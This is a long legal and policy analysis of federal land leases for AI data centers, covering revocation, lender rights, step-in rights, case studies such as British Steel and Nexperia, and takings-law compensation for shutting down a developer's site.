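The Army has been less willing to bargain. Its January 2026 solicitation offered 50-year leases on land at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. Under the Department of the Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a company accepted the Army's sample lease by submitting a proposal, and "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation". If the documents conflicted, the Army would decide which one prevailed. The Army kept the right to reopen negotiations after choosing a winner, but only over how much the winner would pay.

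In DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, economist Jason Walter said that the government seemed to control most elements of any agreement. The Army may not have held to this position. When it announced its choices for Fort Bliss and Dugway, it wrote that its Corps of Engineers would conduct "lease negotiations". Those talks may be only about price and engineering, or the Army may have found that companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars under its standard terms.

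At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the parties would have started with a non-binding term sheet and tried to negotiate a lease within 90 days, so a tenant could have bargained over the grounds for ending it.

Unlike the Energy Department, the Army also has the power, by default, to revoke a lease "at any time". It leases spare land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which requires every lease to include this power unless the Secretary of the service concerned determines that leaving it out will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The Secretary doesn't need to show that the tenant did anything wrong to revoke the lease.

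A separate rule limits leases to five years unless the Secretary finds that a longer one meets the same test. For an Army data center, the Secretary would therefore decide the lease's length separately from whether the government can revoke it. A Secretary who approves a 50-year term hasn't necessarily given up the power to revoke, and could in principle revoke the lease days after signing it. The statute also allows the lease to give the tenant a partial remedy, the first right to buy the land if the government revokes the lease in order to sell it.

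It would be hard to borrow $12 billion against a lease like that. The Secretary could drop the power or keep a narrower version, such as one that applies only in a national emergency. Long military leases have precedents. The Army signed three 50-year leases at Fort Sam Houston in Texas in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases*. But those were for renovating existing buildings, which costs far less than building a data center.

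The finding about revocation affects the government's leverage over an AI developer more than almost anything else in the lease. It determines whether the Army can threaten to end the lease over any disagreement or must first find a default or some other ground in the contract.

### Lenders and subtenants

A company that builds a data center usually borrows much of the money. On leased land, the lender's security is the tenant's lease and the buildings, and the lender can lose both if the landlord terminates the lease. Lenders therefore ask for the right to cure the tenant's default themselves.

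In a typical commercial ground lease, the landlord has to send the tenant's lender a copy of any default notice and give it more time than the tenant gets to fix the default. The lender can pay overdue rent itself. If fixing the default requires possession of the site, as with unfinished construction, the lender gets time to foreclose and either take over the lease or sell it to another company. Many landlords also promise the lender a new lease on the same terms if the old one ends anyway, for example in the tenant's bankruptcy.

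These rights weaken a government that is using a minor default as a pretext. If the tenant misses a rent payment and its bank pays, the government loses its ground for termination. But a bank can't make an AI developer hand over test results. If the lease treats the developer's refusal as a default, the bank's best way to save its loan may be to press the tenant to replace the developer, which would add to the government's leverage.

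The Oak Ridge requirements give the department control over the tenant's borrowing but don't include a right for lenders to cure a default. The tenant can't pledge its lease or the project's cash flows without written approval. The lender might need a second approval to foreclose, because foreclosure would transfer the lease. The tenant also needs approval for a cross-default clause, under which a default on another agreement would count as a default on the lease. The department can't unreasonably refuse this approval, but the rule on pledges has no such limit.

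The department could even be the lender. Its Loan Programs Office can finance up to 80 percent of the eligible costs of energy projects, including some that support data centers, and its loans must rank ahead of or equally with those of other secured lenders. A right to cure wouldn't protect the tenant much if the landlord and the main lender were the same department.

The AI developer needs protection too. When a landlord terminates a lease because the tenant defaulted, any subleases usually end with it. OpenAI could therefore lose its data center because SB Energy had broken the ground lease, even if OpenAI had always paid on time. Large subtenants often ask the landlord for a nondisturbance agreement, a promise to leave them in place if the main lease ends. With that promise, terminating the ground lease would remove SB Energy and leave OpenAI renting directly from the government. The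 government would lose most of its threat, but it would have a contract with the company whose conduct it wanted to influence.

### From notice to an empty building

Termination for cause starts with a notice of default. The tenant gets time to fix the default, and then the lenders do. If neither fixes it, the government can send a notice of termination. If the tenant still doesn't leave, the government normally asks a court for possession, and federal marshals can remove the occupants once the court orders it. The developer removes its chips, and the tenant demolishes the building or hands it over.

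Any timetable for an AI site is a guess. One possibility for the example site is:

| Stage | Assumed time | State of the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's time to cure | 2 months | Running |
| Lenders' extra time | 4 months | Running |
| Court case over possession | 3 months | Running |
| Remaining search for another site | 3 months | Idle |

The developer still needs 12 months to find room elsewhere, but it can start looking when the first notice arrives. Its chips are then idle for three months instead of 12, which reduces the cost of idle chips from $6 billion to $1.5 billion. If it also bears the $12 billion loss on the buildings, its total loss falls from $18 billion to $13.5 billion. At a 10 percent chance of termination, the largest demand it should accept falls from $1.8 billion to $1.35 billion. Three months is also quick for a court case with this much money at stake, and a longer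 case would help the developer further.

The delay is a bigger problem if officials want to stop a particular training run. The developer could finish it and copy the weights elsewhere before the marshals arrived. Ending a lease might work as a penalty for years of bad conduct, but it's nearly useless in an emergency.

On a fenced military base, the government could in theory act faster by turning the data center's staff away at the gate, though this might break the lease. Turning staff away would be harder on the 95 acres at Oak Ridge, which are outside the laboratory's fence and have no special access restrictions.

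### The Washington golf courses

The federal government recently terminated a lease about four weeks after notifying the tenant that it was in default. In 2020 the National Park Service awarded a nonprofit, the National Links Trust, a 50-year lease to run and refurbish Washington's three municipal golf courses, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Alsobrooks (2026). The administration sent the default notice in early December 2025. Golf News Net's *Trump administration terminates National Links Trust's 50-year lease* (2025) cites a Washington Post report that the notice didn't identify specific problems or explain how to fix them. The Interior Department, which oversees the Park Service, terminated the lease on December 30. The trust said the termination was "effective immediately", The Washington Times (2026) reported.

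The department said it ended the lease because the trust hadn't completed required improvements or offered a satisfactory plan to cure its defaults. The administration also accused the trust of not paying rent. The trust disputed the rent claim, as Richards (2026) reported in *‘Devastated’ golf nonprofit disputes Trump claim that it didn’t pay rent*, and said it had met all its obligations. Senators asked the department in January to explain the termination and had received no reply by July, according to a second letter, from the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026).

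The government may have had another motive. In June 2026 President Trump announced plans for a new course that could host the U.S. Open at East Potomac, one of the three. It's hard to tell from outside whether the government ended the lease because of the defaults or used them as a convenient way to get the land back.

In May 2026 the trust announced a new lease for the other two courses, Rock Creek and Langston, and permission to stay at East Potomac temporarily, as DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026) reported in *Trump admin rehires golf nonprofit after monthslong conflict*. Whatever the motive, the termination worked as leverage. Within five months, a tenant that the government had accused of serious defaults was back in charge of two courses, and the government had regained the one it planned to rebuild.

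A lawsuit over East Potomac is unlikely to settle whether the trust was in default, because it challenges the rebuilding, on the ground that an 1897 act of Congress set the park aside for public recreation. WTOP (2026) reported that the case was still in court in May. Trump had said that work would begin on September 1, but Fortune (2026) reported no signs of activity at the site that week.

A data center tenant with billions of dollars at stake would be harder to remove than a golf nonprofit, because its lenders would insist on notice and cure rights and sue to enforce them. Still, the trust's 50-year lease lasted about five years. An AI company considering federal land would be wise to check what the lease counts as a default and who decides whether one has occurred.

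### The offshore wind buyouts

The government can avoid arguing about fault by paying the tenant to leave, as the Interior Department did in its $2.7 billion of offshore wind buyouts. The administration had first tried and failed to block wind farm construction on national security grounds, according to the Washington Examiner's *Interior Department kills four more offshore wind projects in $765 million deal*.

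The California Attorney General's complaint describes one of these deals, with Golden State Wind, which holds a lease off California. Its corporate affiliates first invest up to $120.24 million in fossil fuel projects, equal to the company's winning bid for the lease minus certain credits. The United States then pays Golden State Wind the same amount from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court judgments and settlements against the government. The company also reportedly agreed not to pursue other offshore wind projects in the country.

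The buyouts also influenced what the companies did next. In the $765 million deal that the Washington Examiner described, affiliates of the energy company Invenergy gave up four leases, and the money is to go into gas-fired power plants and other energy projects. A government that bought out an AI site could similarly ask the developer not to train certain models elsewhere. The developer would have to agree, and the price would presumably be higher.

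The administration didn't need a new vote to pay for the buyouts because Congress has already appropriated the Judgment Fund. This makes it easier for a government to close a site it has come to dislike. But the fund exists to settle legal claims, so the government can use it only when there is a claim to settle.

Seven states led by New York sued on June 2 over the largest deal in these reports, a $928 million offshore wind lease buyout with the French company TotalEnergies, according to ENR's *Seven States Sue Feds Over $928B Offshore Wind Cancelled Lease Deal*. (The "B" in the headline should be "M".) No court appears to have ruled on the buyouts yet. The states won a separate case over the administration's pause on wind permits. That victory became final in June, when an appeals court dismissed the government's appeal, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Secures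 Final Victory As Court Dismisses Trump Administration's Appeal* (2026).

A finished data center would cost much more to buy out than the wind leases did. TotalEnergies hadn't started its projects, and the payment to Golden State Wind was based on its bid for the lease. At the example site, the buildings and power equipment alone cost $12 billion, more than four times as much as all the wind buyouts combined.

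The government might also have to pay twice. Under the usual rule, a tenant that voluntarily gives up its lease doesn't end its subtenant's rights. If SB Energy took the money and left Portsmouth, OpenAI could still have years left on its own 20-year lease, and the government would need a second deal to get the site back.

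## Taking over operation without ending the lease

Evicting a tenant takes months, which is too slow if officials want to stop a particular training run. A step-in right, which lets its holder temporarily take over a facility's operation without ending the agreement or acquiring ownership, could work faster.

### How a public authority steps in

Step-in rights are common in public-private partnerships, in which a company builds and runs a road, hospital or prison under a long contract with a public authority. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) describes the usual terms and includes a sample clause.

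The usual triggers are an emergency, a serious risk to people, property or the environment, or a legal duty to keep a service going. They apply whether or not the company caused the problem. The authority should step in only if it reasonably believes that action is essential and that it, or a contractor it appoints, is better placed to act than the company.

These triggers suit a fire better than a dangerous AI model. In the sample clause, an emergency has to disrupt the facility's normal operation and require the emergency services. A training run that alarmed officials might do neither, since the data center would still be working normally. The trigger for serious risks to health or safety might cover such a run, if the government could show that it reasonably believed the model posed such a risk. The sample also has an optional trigger for any "overriding public interest reason", which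 investors would resist because it would be much easier to meet. A government that cares about AI safety would do better to name the events it has in mind, such as an ongoing theft of model weights.

Where practicable, the authority gives written notice of what it will do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to stay. In an emergency it can act first and send the notice afterward. If the company has broken the contract, it normally gets a chance to fix the breach before the authority steps in.

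The authority can take over the whole project or only the affected part, for hours, weeks or longer. French contracts sometimes set a time limit, such as six months. The company has to provide access and staff and must not obstruct the authority. The authority doesn't have to fix the problem that led it to step in.

Who pays depends mostly on fault. If the company was not at fault, the authority covers its own costs and compensates the company enough to leave it no worse off. If the company broke the contract, it pays the authority's costs. In France a cap sometimes applies, such as 15 percent of the project's price. For the $12 billion of buildings and power equipment at the example site, that would be $1.8 billion.

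An authority that pays a company to run a hospital can deduct these costs from its next payment. At an AI site, the tenant pays rent to the government, so the government would have to bill the tenant for the costs or require a bank guarantee in advance, as some French projects do.

The authority may also be liable for damage it causes. British guidance proposes that when an authority steps in and the company is not at fault, the authority should cover the company's direct losses if the authority fails to follow good industry practice. In some EU countries and Australia, an authority responding to a company's breach may accept liability only for fraud, bad faith or gross negligence in an emergency. The contract should also settle who bears the risk of damage that appears later. For example, if a government contractor installed different cooling controls, the tenant would have to maintain a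 system it hadn't chosen.

The authority hands back control by giving reasonable notice (at least five business days in the sample clause), and the company resumes its work. If the company still hasn't fixed its breach, the termination process continues from where it stopped. Some Australian contracts require the authority to leave once the problem is over, but contracts in some other countries have no such rule. An AI lease would need one, because otherwise a government could make its temporary control permanent.

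### When a lender steps in

Lenders often have step-in rights too, but they use them to protect their loans. A lender signs a direct agreement with the authority, which promises to warn the lender before terminating the company's contract. The lender can then appoint another company to help perform the contract and fix the breach, or find a permanent replacement. In return, the lender generally has to pay any known debts to the authority.

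If the lender and the authority both want to step in, the lender typically goes first, according to the World Bank, although lenders in some Australian projects agree to put the authority's rights ahead of their own. The order would matter a great deal at an AI site, because a bank would want the chips running and the rent coming in, while the government might want everything switched off. How well a lender's right would hold up in a dispute is uncertain, because courts have rarely, if ever, tested one properly.

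### What the American lease documents contain

No public document for the American projects appears to give the government a step-in right. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy reserved the right to enter the land at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, for purposes "not inconsistent with" the tenant's permitted use. Switching off the computers would be hard to reconcile with a lease for running a data center. The department's right to keep the buildings begins only when the lease ends, so it doesn't let the department run them before then.

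Another clause that the department may require at Oak Ridge comes a little closer to letting it take over operation. The clause would require the tenant to cooperate in making "reasonable modifications" to its activities to accommodate the department's own facilities and programs. The department could use this to ask for a change that protected the laboratory next door, but the tenant would still run the data center.

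The military's notices also leave operation to the company. The Department of the Army (2026) wants tenants that will own, maintain and operate the data centers. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) offered land on five bases for "private commercial data center use". The department asked for first refusal on any power generated on site, which would let it buy the electricity but not run the plant. In answers to bidders' questions, it wrote that any use of the data centers by its units would fall under a separate agreement outside the lease.

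The government may still be able to add step-in rights at Fort Bliss, Dugway and Savannah River, where the agencies have announced negotiations but no signed leases. Adding them to the ground lease wouldn't be enough, because that lease binds only the site tenant. The World Bank advises that a company's contracts with other parties should also recognize the authority's right to step in. At Portsmouth, OpenAI's lease from SB Energy would therefore need matching terms. OpenAI has already signed that lease, so if it lacks them, the government would need OpenAI's consent to add them.

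### A step-in at the example site

Suppose both leases at the example site include a step-in right, and officials arrive during a training run. They can control the land by deciding who enters, and they can take over the building, the power equipment and the cooling plant. Many companies run this kind of equipment, so the government could hire a contractor if the tenant's technicians refused to help.

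The chips are harder to take over. The developer owns them, along with the passwords and the software that assigns work to them. Officials could have physical access to $20 billion of chips and be unable to give them instructions. They could erase the machines and install their own software, but that would destroy the training run they had taken over, and they would be using someone else's property.

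The developer may also have encrypted the weights and kept the keys at another site. The chips hold a working copy in memory during the run, but that copy disappears when the power goes off. The government can't read the saved copies on disk without the keys.

Keeping engineers who can run the training may be the government's biggest problem. Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. An 800-megawatt site would have many times more chips. The engineers who know how to restart the run work for the developer, possibly in another state, and they could resign even if a clause required the company to provide staff.

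What the government could achieve therefore depends on what it wants to do:

| Aim | What the government needs | Possible without the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the site powered and cooled | Electricity, building controls, technicians | Probably |
| Switch the site off | Access to the electrical switches | Yes |
| Preserve evidence | Disks, logs and encryption keys | Partly |
| Continue the training run | Chips, code, data, keys and the developer's engineers | Almost certainly not |

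Keeping the site running would be fairly cheap. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, 800 megawatts of electricity costs about $35 million a month. But if the developer's staff had walked out, the government would soon be paying to cool idle chips.

Switching the site off is easy, but it erases whatever the chips hold in memory, which might be the best evidence of what the model was doing. Leaving it on gives the developer time to log in remotely and delete files. Officials could first disconnect the site from outside networks, although this might also stop the run if it depended on keys or data from another site. The safest course is probably to disconnect the site, copy the disks and logs, and then shut down the chips before the cooling. The developer might still resume the run elsewhere from a saved copy.

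A government couldn't realistically continue the training run against the developer's wishes. The World Bank cautions that step-in rights may not suit a project if the authority has no experience running similar projects and can't find qualified contractors. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they are the developer's competitors, so the developer would have good reason to object to their engineers looking through its code.

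A government might find it more practical to let the developer's staff keep running the computers and give them orders. In some countries, a step-in right includes the power to direct the company's work. A government could use that power to order a safety test or a pause in training, but it would have trouble telling whether the staff had done the test properly.

A step-in is a smaller threat than termination because the developer would eventually get the site back. If the government switched off the example site for six months without paying compensation, the developer would lose $0.5 billion a month, or about $3 billion in total. If the developer saw a 10 percent chance of a step-in, it should accept a demand that costs up to $0.3 billion, compared with $1.8 billion under the original threat to end the lease. But a step-in would also cost the government less, so the developer might think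 it more likely. If the developer put the chance of a step-in at 60 percent, the threat would be as strong as the original one.

If the contract treats the step-in as nobody's fault and compensates the developer as well as the tenant, the threat would lose its force and the government would owe that $3 billion. The government might still think this a fair price for stopping a dangerous training run.

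### British Steel

In April 2025 the British government took control of British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe without buying it. The plant had the country's last two working blast furnaces. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, said the company was losing about £700,000 a day and planned to close the furnaces. Ministers said Jingye was refusing to buy enough raw materials to keep them running. A blast furnace that runs out of fuel can cool and suffer damage that makes it very expensive to restart, so the government had little time.

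The government had no contractual step-in right, so it recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 that day. The act lets a minister order a steel company to keep using its plant. If the company doesn't comply, the minister can enter the site, by force if necessary, and take control of the plant. Jingye kept its shares.

The government was able to keep the furnaces burning by arranging for coal and iron ore and providing money for materials and wages. The plant's workers knew how to make steel and wanted to keep their jobs, so the government didn't need that expertise itself. Workers reportedly turned Jingye executives away from the site on the day Parliament met. But government control didn't make the plant profitable, so public money had to cover the costs Jingye would no longer pay.

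An AI developer's engineers might be less helpful, because they could easily find work elsewhere and many would own shares in the company whose site the government had taken over. But a data center doesn't need constant attention. The government could leave it switched off for a month, and the developer could then restart training from a saved copy. Stopping a training run is therefore much easier for a government than keeping a steelworks running.

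### Nexperia

The Dutch government tried a more limited form of control over Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the economic affairs minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. The minister said serious problems in how the company was run could lead to important technology and production leaving Europe. The order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions for a year, while the company's own managers could continue ordinary production.

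Separately, a Dutch court suspended the Chinese chief executive at the request of Nexperia executives and put almost all the shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but had lost control of its Dutch headquarters.

The order couldn't be enforced at Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, China, which packaged most of its chips. On October 4, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Chinese unit later told its staff not to follow instructions from the Netherlands, and headquarters stopped sending it the silicon wafers it made into finished chips. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but cars need a lot of them. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico.

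China began to allow some exports again in November. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order, calling the move a gesture of goodwill after talks with the Chinese authorities. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech didn't regain control. The government had kept the European part of the company from moving, but it couldn't make the company work as a whole.

A government that took over operation of the example site would have a similar problem, since it would control only a fifth of the developer's computing. The developer could refuse to send software updates or keys from its other sites, just as the Chinese unit refused to follow orders from Nijmegen. The chips would then sit idle, which would be enough if the government wanted to stop the training there but useless if it wanted the model.

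## What courts can stop and what the government must pay

A company that the US government removes from federal land can usually sue for money, but it will have trouble getting the site back. This is because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has given that consent in several statutes, and the two most important here send claims to different courts with different powers.

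### Which court, and what it can order

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a company challenge an agency's decision in a federal district court. The court can set the decision aside if the agency acted arbitrarily or broke the law, but it can't award damages. The Tucker Act allows claims for money under a government contract. Claims for more than $10,000 must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but has no general power to issue injunctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) explains.

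A tenant that asks a district court to restore its lease may therefore be told that it has a contract claim and should ask another court for money. The Supreme Court took this approach to federal grants in 2025. In April it let the Department of Education go ahead and cancel dozens of grants, because the district court probably had no power to order the payments. In August, in a case about medical research grants, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote to split the dispute, so that the district court could review the agency's policy but claims over the terminated grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can't hear a claim while the plaintiff has a case on substantially the same facts pending in another court, so a plaintiff might have to bring the two cases one after the other.

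Both rulings were preliminary, and lower courts are still working out what they mean. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) described a case in which a district court kept several states' challenge to a White House budget directive because the states weren't asking for payment under particular grants. In October 2026 an appeals court seemed to doubt that Harvard's case over more than $2 billion in frozen funding belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

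A court might treat a data center tenant's suit as a contract dispute even if the tenant asks for the land rather than money, because its right to the land comes from the lease. The tenant would have a stronger case if it could challenge a general policy, such as an announcement that the department would end the lease of any site whose developer refused a safety test. Even then, defeating the policy wouldn't automatically restore the lease.

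Offshore wind companies have had more success. In December 2025 the Trump administration halted five wind farms under construction on federal leases, citing national security. By February all five had won emergency relief, according to *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration's Offshore Wind Freeze*, by the environmental group NRDC. One of them, Sunrise Wind, had already cost $7 billion (JURIST, *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress*, 2026). At Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, the judge found the suspension "arbitrary and capricious" (Friedman and Joselow, 2026).

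Speed mattered to these companies. Revolution Wind's lawyer told the court that the delay was costing more than $1.4 million a day and that a specialized ship the project needed would leave in February, according to Michigan Public (2026). Shutting down the example site would cost the developer $0.5 billion a month, or about $16 million a day.

The wind companies won by challenging the order as an abuse of the government's regulatory power. A data center tenant could do the same if a regulator ordered it to stop work. If the government instead ended the lease as landlord, it would have a better argument that the tenant could only claim money, so an injunction may be harder to win against a host government than against an ordinary regulator.

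The tenant's position is stronger while it still occupies the site, because it can fight eviction in court by denying that it broke the lease. Once it is out, it may not get back in even if it wins a lawsuit over who holds the rights to the land. The Quiet Title Act, which allows some of these suits, lets the government keep the property after losing if it pays compensation.

### Seizure without legal authority

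Courts can stop a seizure that has no legal basis. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States.

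Congress hadn't authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it hadn't met the conditions in either. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also lets the president require companies to put certain government orders first. The government called that act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome". The Court ruled that the president had no power of his own to take the mills.

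The government had also argued that the companies should accept the seizure and claim compensation later. The Court disagreed because earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful taking, and the harm to a working business would be hard to measure. An AI developer could make the same argument about an interrupted training run.

The companies won 55 days after the seizure order. A district judge had ruled for them after about three weeks, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. A 55-day seizure of the example site would cost the developer about $0.9 billion.

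Truman had no contract with the steel companies that allowed him to take over their mills, but a host government might have a lease that includes a step-in right. Officials could then rely on a clause the tenant had signed, and the dispute would be about what it meant. If they went further than the clause or any statute allowed, they would be in much the same position as Truman.

### Paying for a temporary taking

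When the government lawfully takes private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". The main precedent for temporary takings is the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945). In 1942 the government took over about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a 20-year lease. A jury awarded the company $38,597.86, roughly a year's rent for empty space. The company had offered to prove that it spent more than $46,000 on moving out and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. It also offered to prove that it still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

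The Court ordered a new trial. The government had to pay the price a long-term tenant would charge someone to use the space temporarily, which would reflect the cost of moving out. It had to pay separately for fixtures and permanent equipment that it destroyed or made less valuable, but not for lost business or goodwill.

A six-month shutdown of the example site would cost the developer $3 billion. About $1 billion of that is lost business, which the government wouldn't have to cover. The other $2 billion is the falling value of the chips. The developer could argue that the taking reduced the value of its equipment, and the government would reply that the chips could have been moved or would have aged anyway.

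If the government seizes and runs a business, it may also have to bear some of the losses. Facing a threatened coal strike in 1943, the government took over most of the nation's mines, flew the American flag at each one and put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking. The company had lost $36,128.96 under government control but received only $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that the government had ordered.

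Four justices thought that the government should generally bear the losses of a business it operates. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote, would have made it pay only for losses that it caused. On Reed's view, the government would owe nothing for a data center that would have lost the same amount under private management.

The government may not have to pay if it closes a business without taking possession of it. In 1942 it ordered nonessential gold mines to close, to free workers and equipment for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wasn't a taking, because the government hadn't occupied or used the mines.

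The government might therefore owe nothing if it orders a developer to stop training, while sending officials in to switch off the same computers could be a taking it must pay for. But the gold mine order applied to a whole industry in wartime, and courts might treat a peacetime order against one company differently.

### Promises broken by later laws

A 50-year lease will probably outlast many of the laws in force when the parties sign it. If Congress later makes it illegal for the government to honor the lease, the tenant may still be able to claim damages.

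The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The government didn't have enough money to cover insured deposits at failing savings banks, so it encouraged healthier banks and investors to take them over. In return, regulators let the buyers count an accounting item called goodwill toward the capital they were required to hold. Congress largely banned this in 1989. The government then seized and liquidated two of the three banks in the case for having too little capital.

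The government relied on two defenses. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts don't read a contract as limiting the government's power to make or change laws unless the contract says so unmistakably. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government isn't liable as a contracting party for "public and general" acts it carries out as a government. Without this rule, a nationwide embargo could put the government in breach of thousands of its contracts.

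The banks won, although the seven justices who sided with them disagreed about why. Four said the unmistakability doctrine didn't apply, because the banks wanted compensation for the new law and weren't trying to block it. The other three thought the doctrine did apply, but that the government's promise was clear enough to satisfy it. The sovereign acts defense failed too. Three justices said the law wasn't "public and general", because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own unfavorable contracts.

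If Congress banned the training of models above a certain size at every data center in the country, a tenant on federal land would probably have no claim under its lease, unless the lease promised compensation for changes in the law. The government would be more likely to have to pay if Congress closed only the data centers on federal land, because that would look more like a landlord trying to escape its leases.

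The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to federal leases in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000). In 1981 two oil companies paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina. The Interior Department was supposed to approve any drilling plan that met the legal requirements within 30 days. The companies' plan met them, but a 1990 law barred approval for at least 13 months, and the companies never got a decision.

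The Court held that the government had repudiated the leases by making clear it wouldn't keep an essential promise. The companies were entitled to restitution, the return of what they had paid, even if they would never have found oil. Justice Breyer compared them to someone who buys a lottery ticket that the seller fails to deliver, and who can get a refund without proving that the ticket would have won.

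The wording of the leases mattered because it made them subject to existing laws and certain future regulations, but not to every new statute. A data center lease would give the tenant much less protection if it applied all future laws to the tenant.

Restitution would also be less useful to a data center tenant than it was to the oil companies. It returns the benefit the government received, and the companies had paid the government $156 million up front. At the example site, most of the tenant's $12 billion went to builders and equipment suppliers. Unless the government kept the buildings, restitution might cover little more than prepaid rent, so the tenant would usually do better to claim damages.

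### The bill at the example site

Suppose the government ends the lease at the example site after five years. The buildings and power equipment cost $12 billion and lose value evenly over 20 years, so they are now worth $9 billion on paper. Assume also that:

- The tenant earns $1.5 billion a year from the developer, after running costs and ground rent, and would have done so for another 15 years.
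- The developer stops paying when the site closes.
- The tenant can't reuse or resell the equipment.
- Future income is discounted at 10 percent a year.

The present value of the lost income is:

$1.5 billion × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁵) / 0.1 = $11.4 billion

The calculation leaves out demolition, legal costs and the developer's chips.

| Rule | Government owes the tenant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clause allowing termination without compensation | $0 | The tenant accepted this risk |
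| Procurement-style convenience clause | $9 billion | Building costs not yet recovered |
| Damages for breach | $11.4 billion | Income lost over 15 years |
| Taking at market value | $9.1 billion to $13.7 billion | Income at market rates, from 20 percent below the tenant's to 20 percent above |

The first rule applies only if the lease clearly says so. For example, a tenant might get nothing if the Army kept its statutory power to revoke the lease at any time.

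The second rule comes from a clause in government purchasing contracts. When an agency cancels a purchase for its own convenience, it generally pays the contractor's costs and a reasonable profit on work already done, but not the profit expected from the rest of the contract. Courts sometimes read the clause into a purchasing contract that omits it. A land lease doesn't automatically include the clause, though this could be less clear if the government took computing power as rent, because it would then be getting a service.

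Damages for breach are meant to put the tenant where it would have been if the government had kept its promise. The tenant has to prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty, which is much easier with a signed 20-year lease with a developer than with a half-empty building.

The last rule applies mainly when the government condemns the lease, meaning it uses its legal power to take the lease for public use. The tenant then gets the market value of its remaining rights, less the rent it would have owed. If data center rents have risen since the tenant signed up its developer, this payment could exceed damages for breach. But the lease may rule out any payment. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant whose lease ended automatically on condemnation had no claim.

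### How secure is a federal lease?

Latitude Media called a federal lease "a policy decision with a signature on it, not a permanent right". It pointed out that the law on offshore leases has a formula for compensating companies whose leases the government cancels, but the laws behind the Department of Energy's data center leases don't.

The missing formula may not matter much. If the department broke a lease, the tenant could still claim damages under ordinary contract law, and at the example site those damages would come to $11.4 billion. The government would have little reason to pay that much for a concession worth $1.5 billion. But the lease is much less secure if it lets the department leave without paying.

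Damages also take a long time to recover. The oil companies joined their lawsuit in October 1992 and won at the Supreme Court in June 2000. The government generally doesn't owe interest on a contract claim for the period before judgment unless the contract or a statute provides for it, though compensation for a taking normally includes interest. If the tenant at the example site received $11.4 billion eight years late and without interest, the payment would be worth about $5.3 billion at the time of the breach. A tenant should therefore ask for an interest clause.

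A court award for a broken lease would probably come from the Judgment Fund, as the wind buyouts did, and not from the agency's own budget, so the officials who break the lease may not feel the cost either. The Department of Energy agreed in the 1980s to collect spent fuel from nuclear power plants and still hasn't done so, though the government has repeatedly had to pay the power companies damages. A court recently upheld another $145 million, the fifth round in that dispute, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (2026).

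The net cost to the government also depends on what it does with the site. If the lease lets it keep the buildings, it could pay $11.4 billion and then rent them to another developer for about $1.5 billion a year, recovering most or all of its money. If it left them empty to stop dangerous training, it would recover nothing. Damages may therefore discourage a shutdown for safety more than one meant to help a favored company.

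### Who gets the money

The payments in the table go to the site tenant, because it holds the lease with the government. The AI developer may get nothing, even if its losses are large. Subcontractors often have the same problem. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Air Force didn't have to compensate a subcontractor for more than $8 million in unpaid expenses after the main contractor went bankrupt, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Says Air Force Needn't Cover Co.'s Unpaid Costs*.

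The developer could claim that the government had taken its contract with the tenant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) makes that claim hard to win. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at less than the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned everything the steel company would produce in 1918 and told it not to deliver to Omnia. Omnia said it lost $990,000. The Court agreed that the contract was property, but held that the government had taken the steel and only "frustrated" the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

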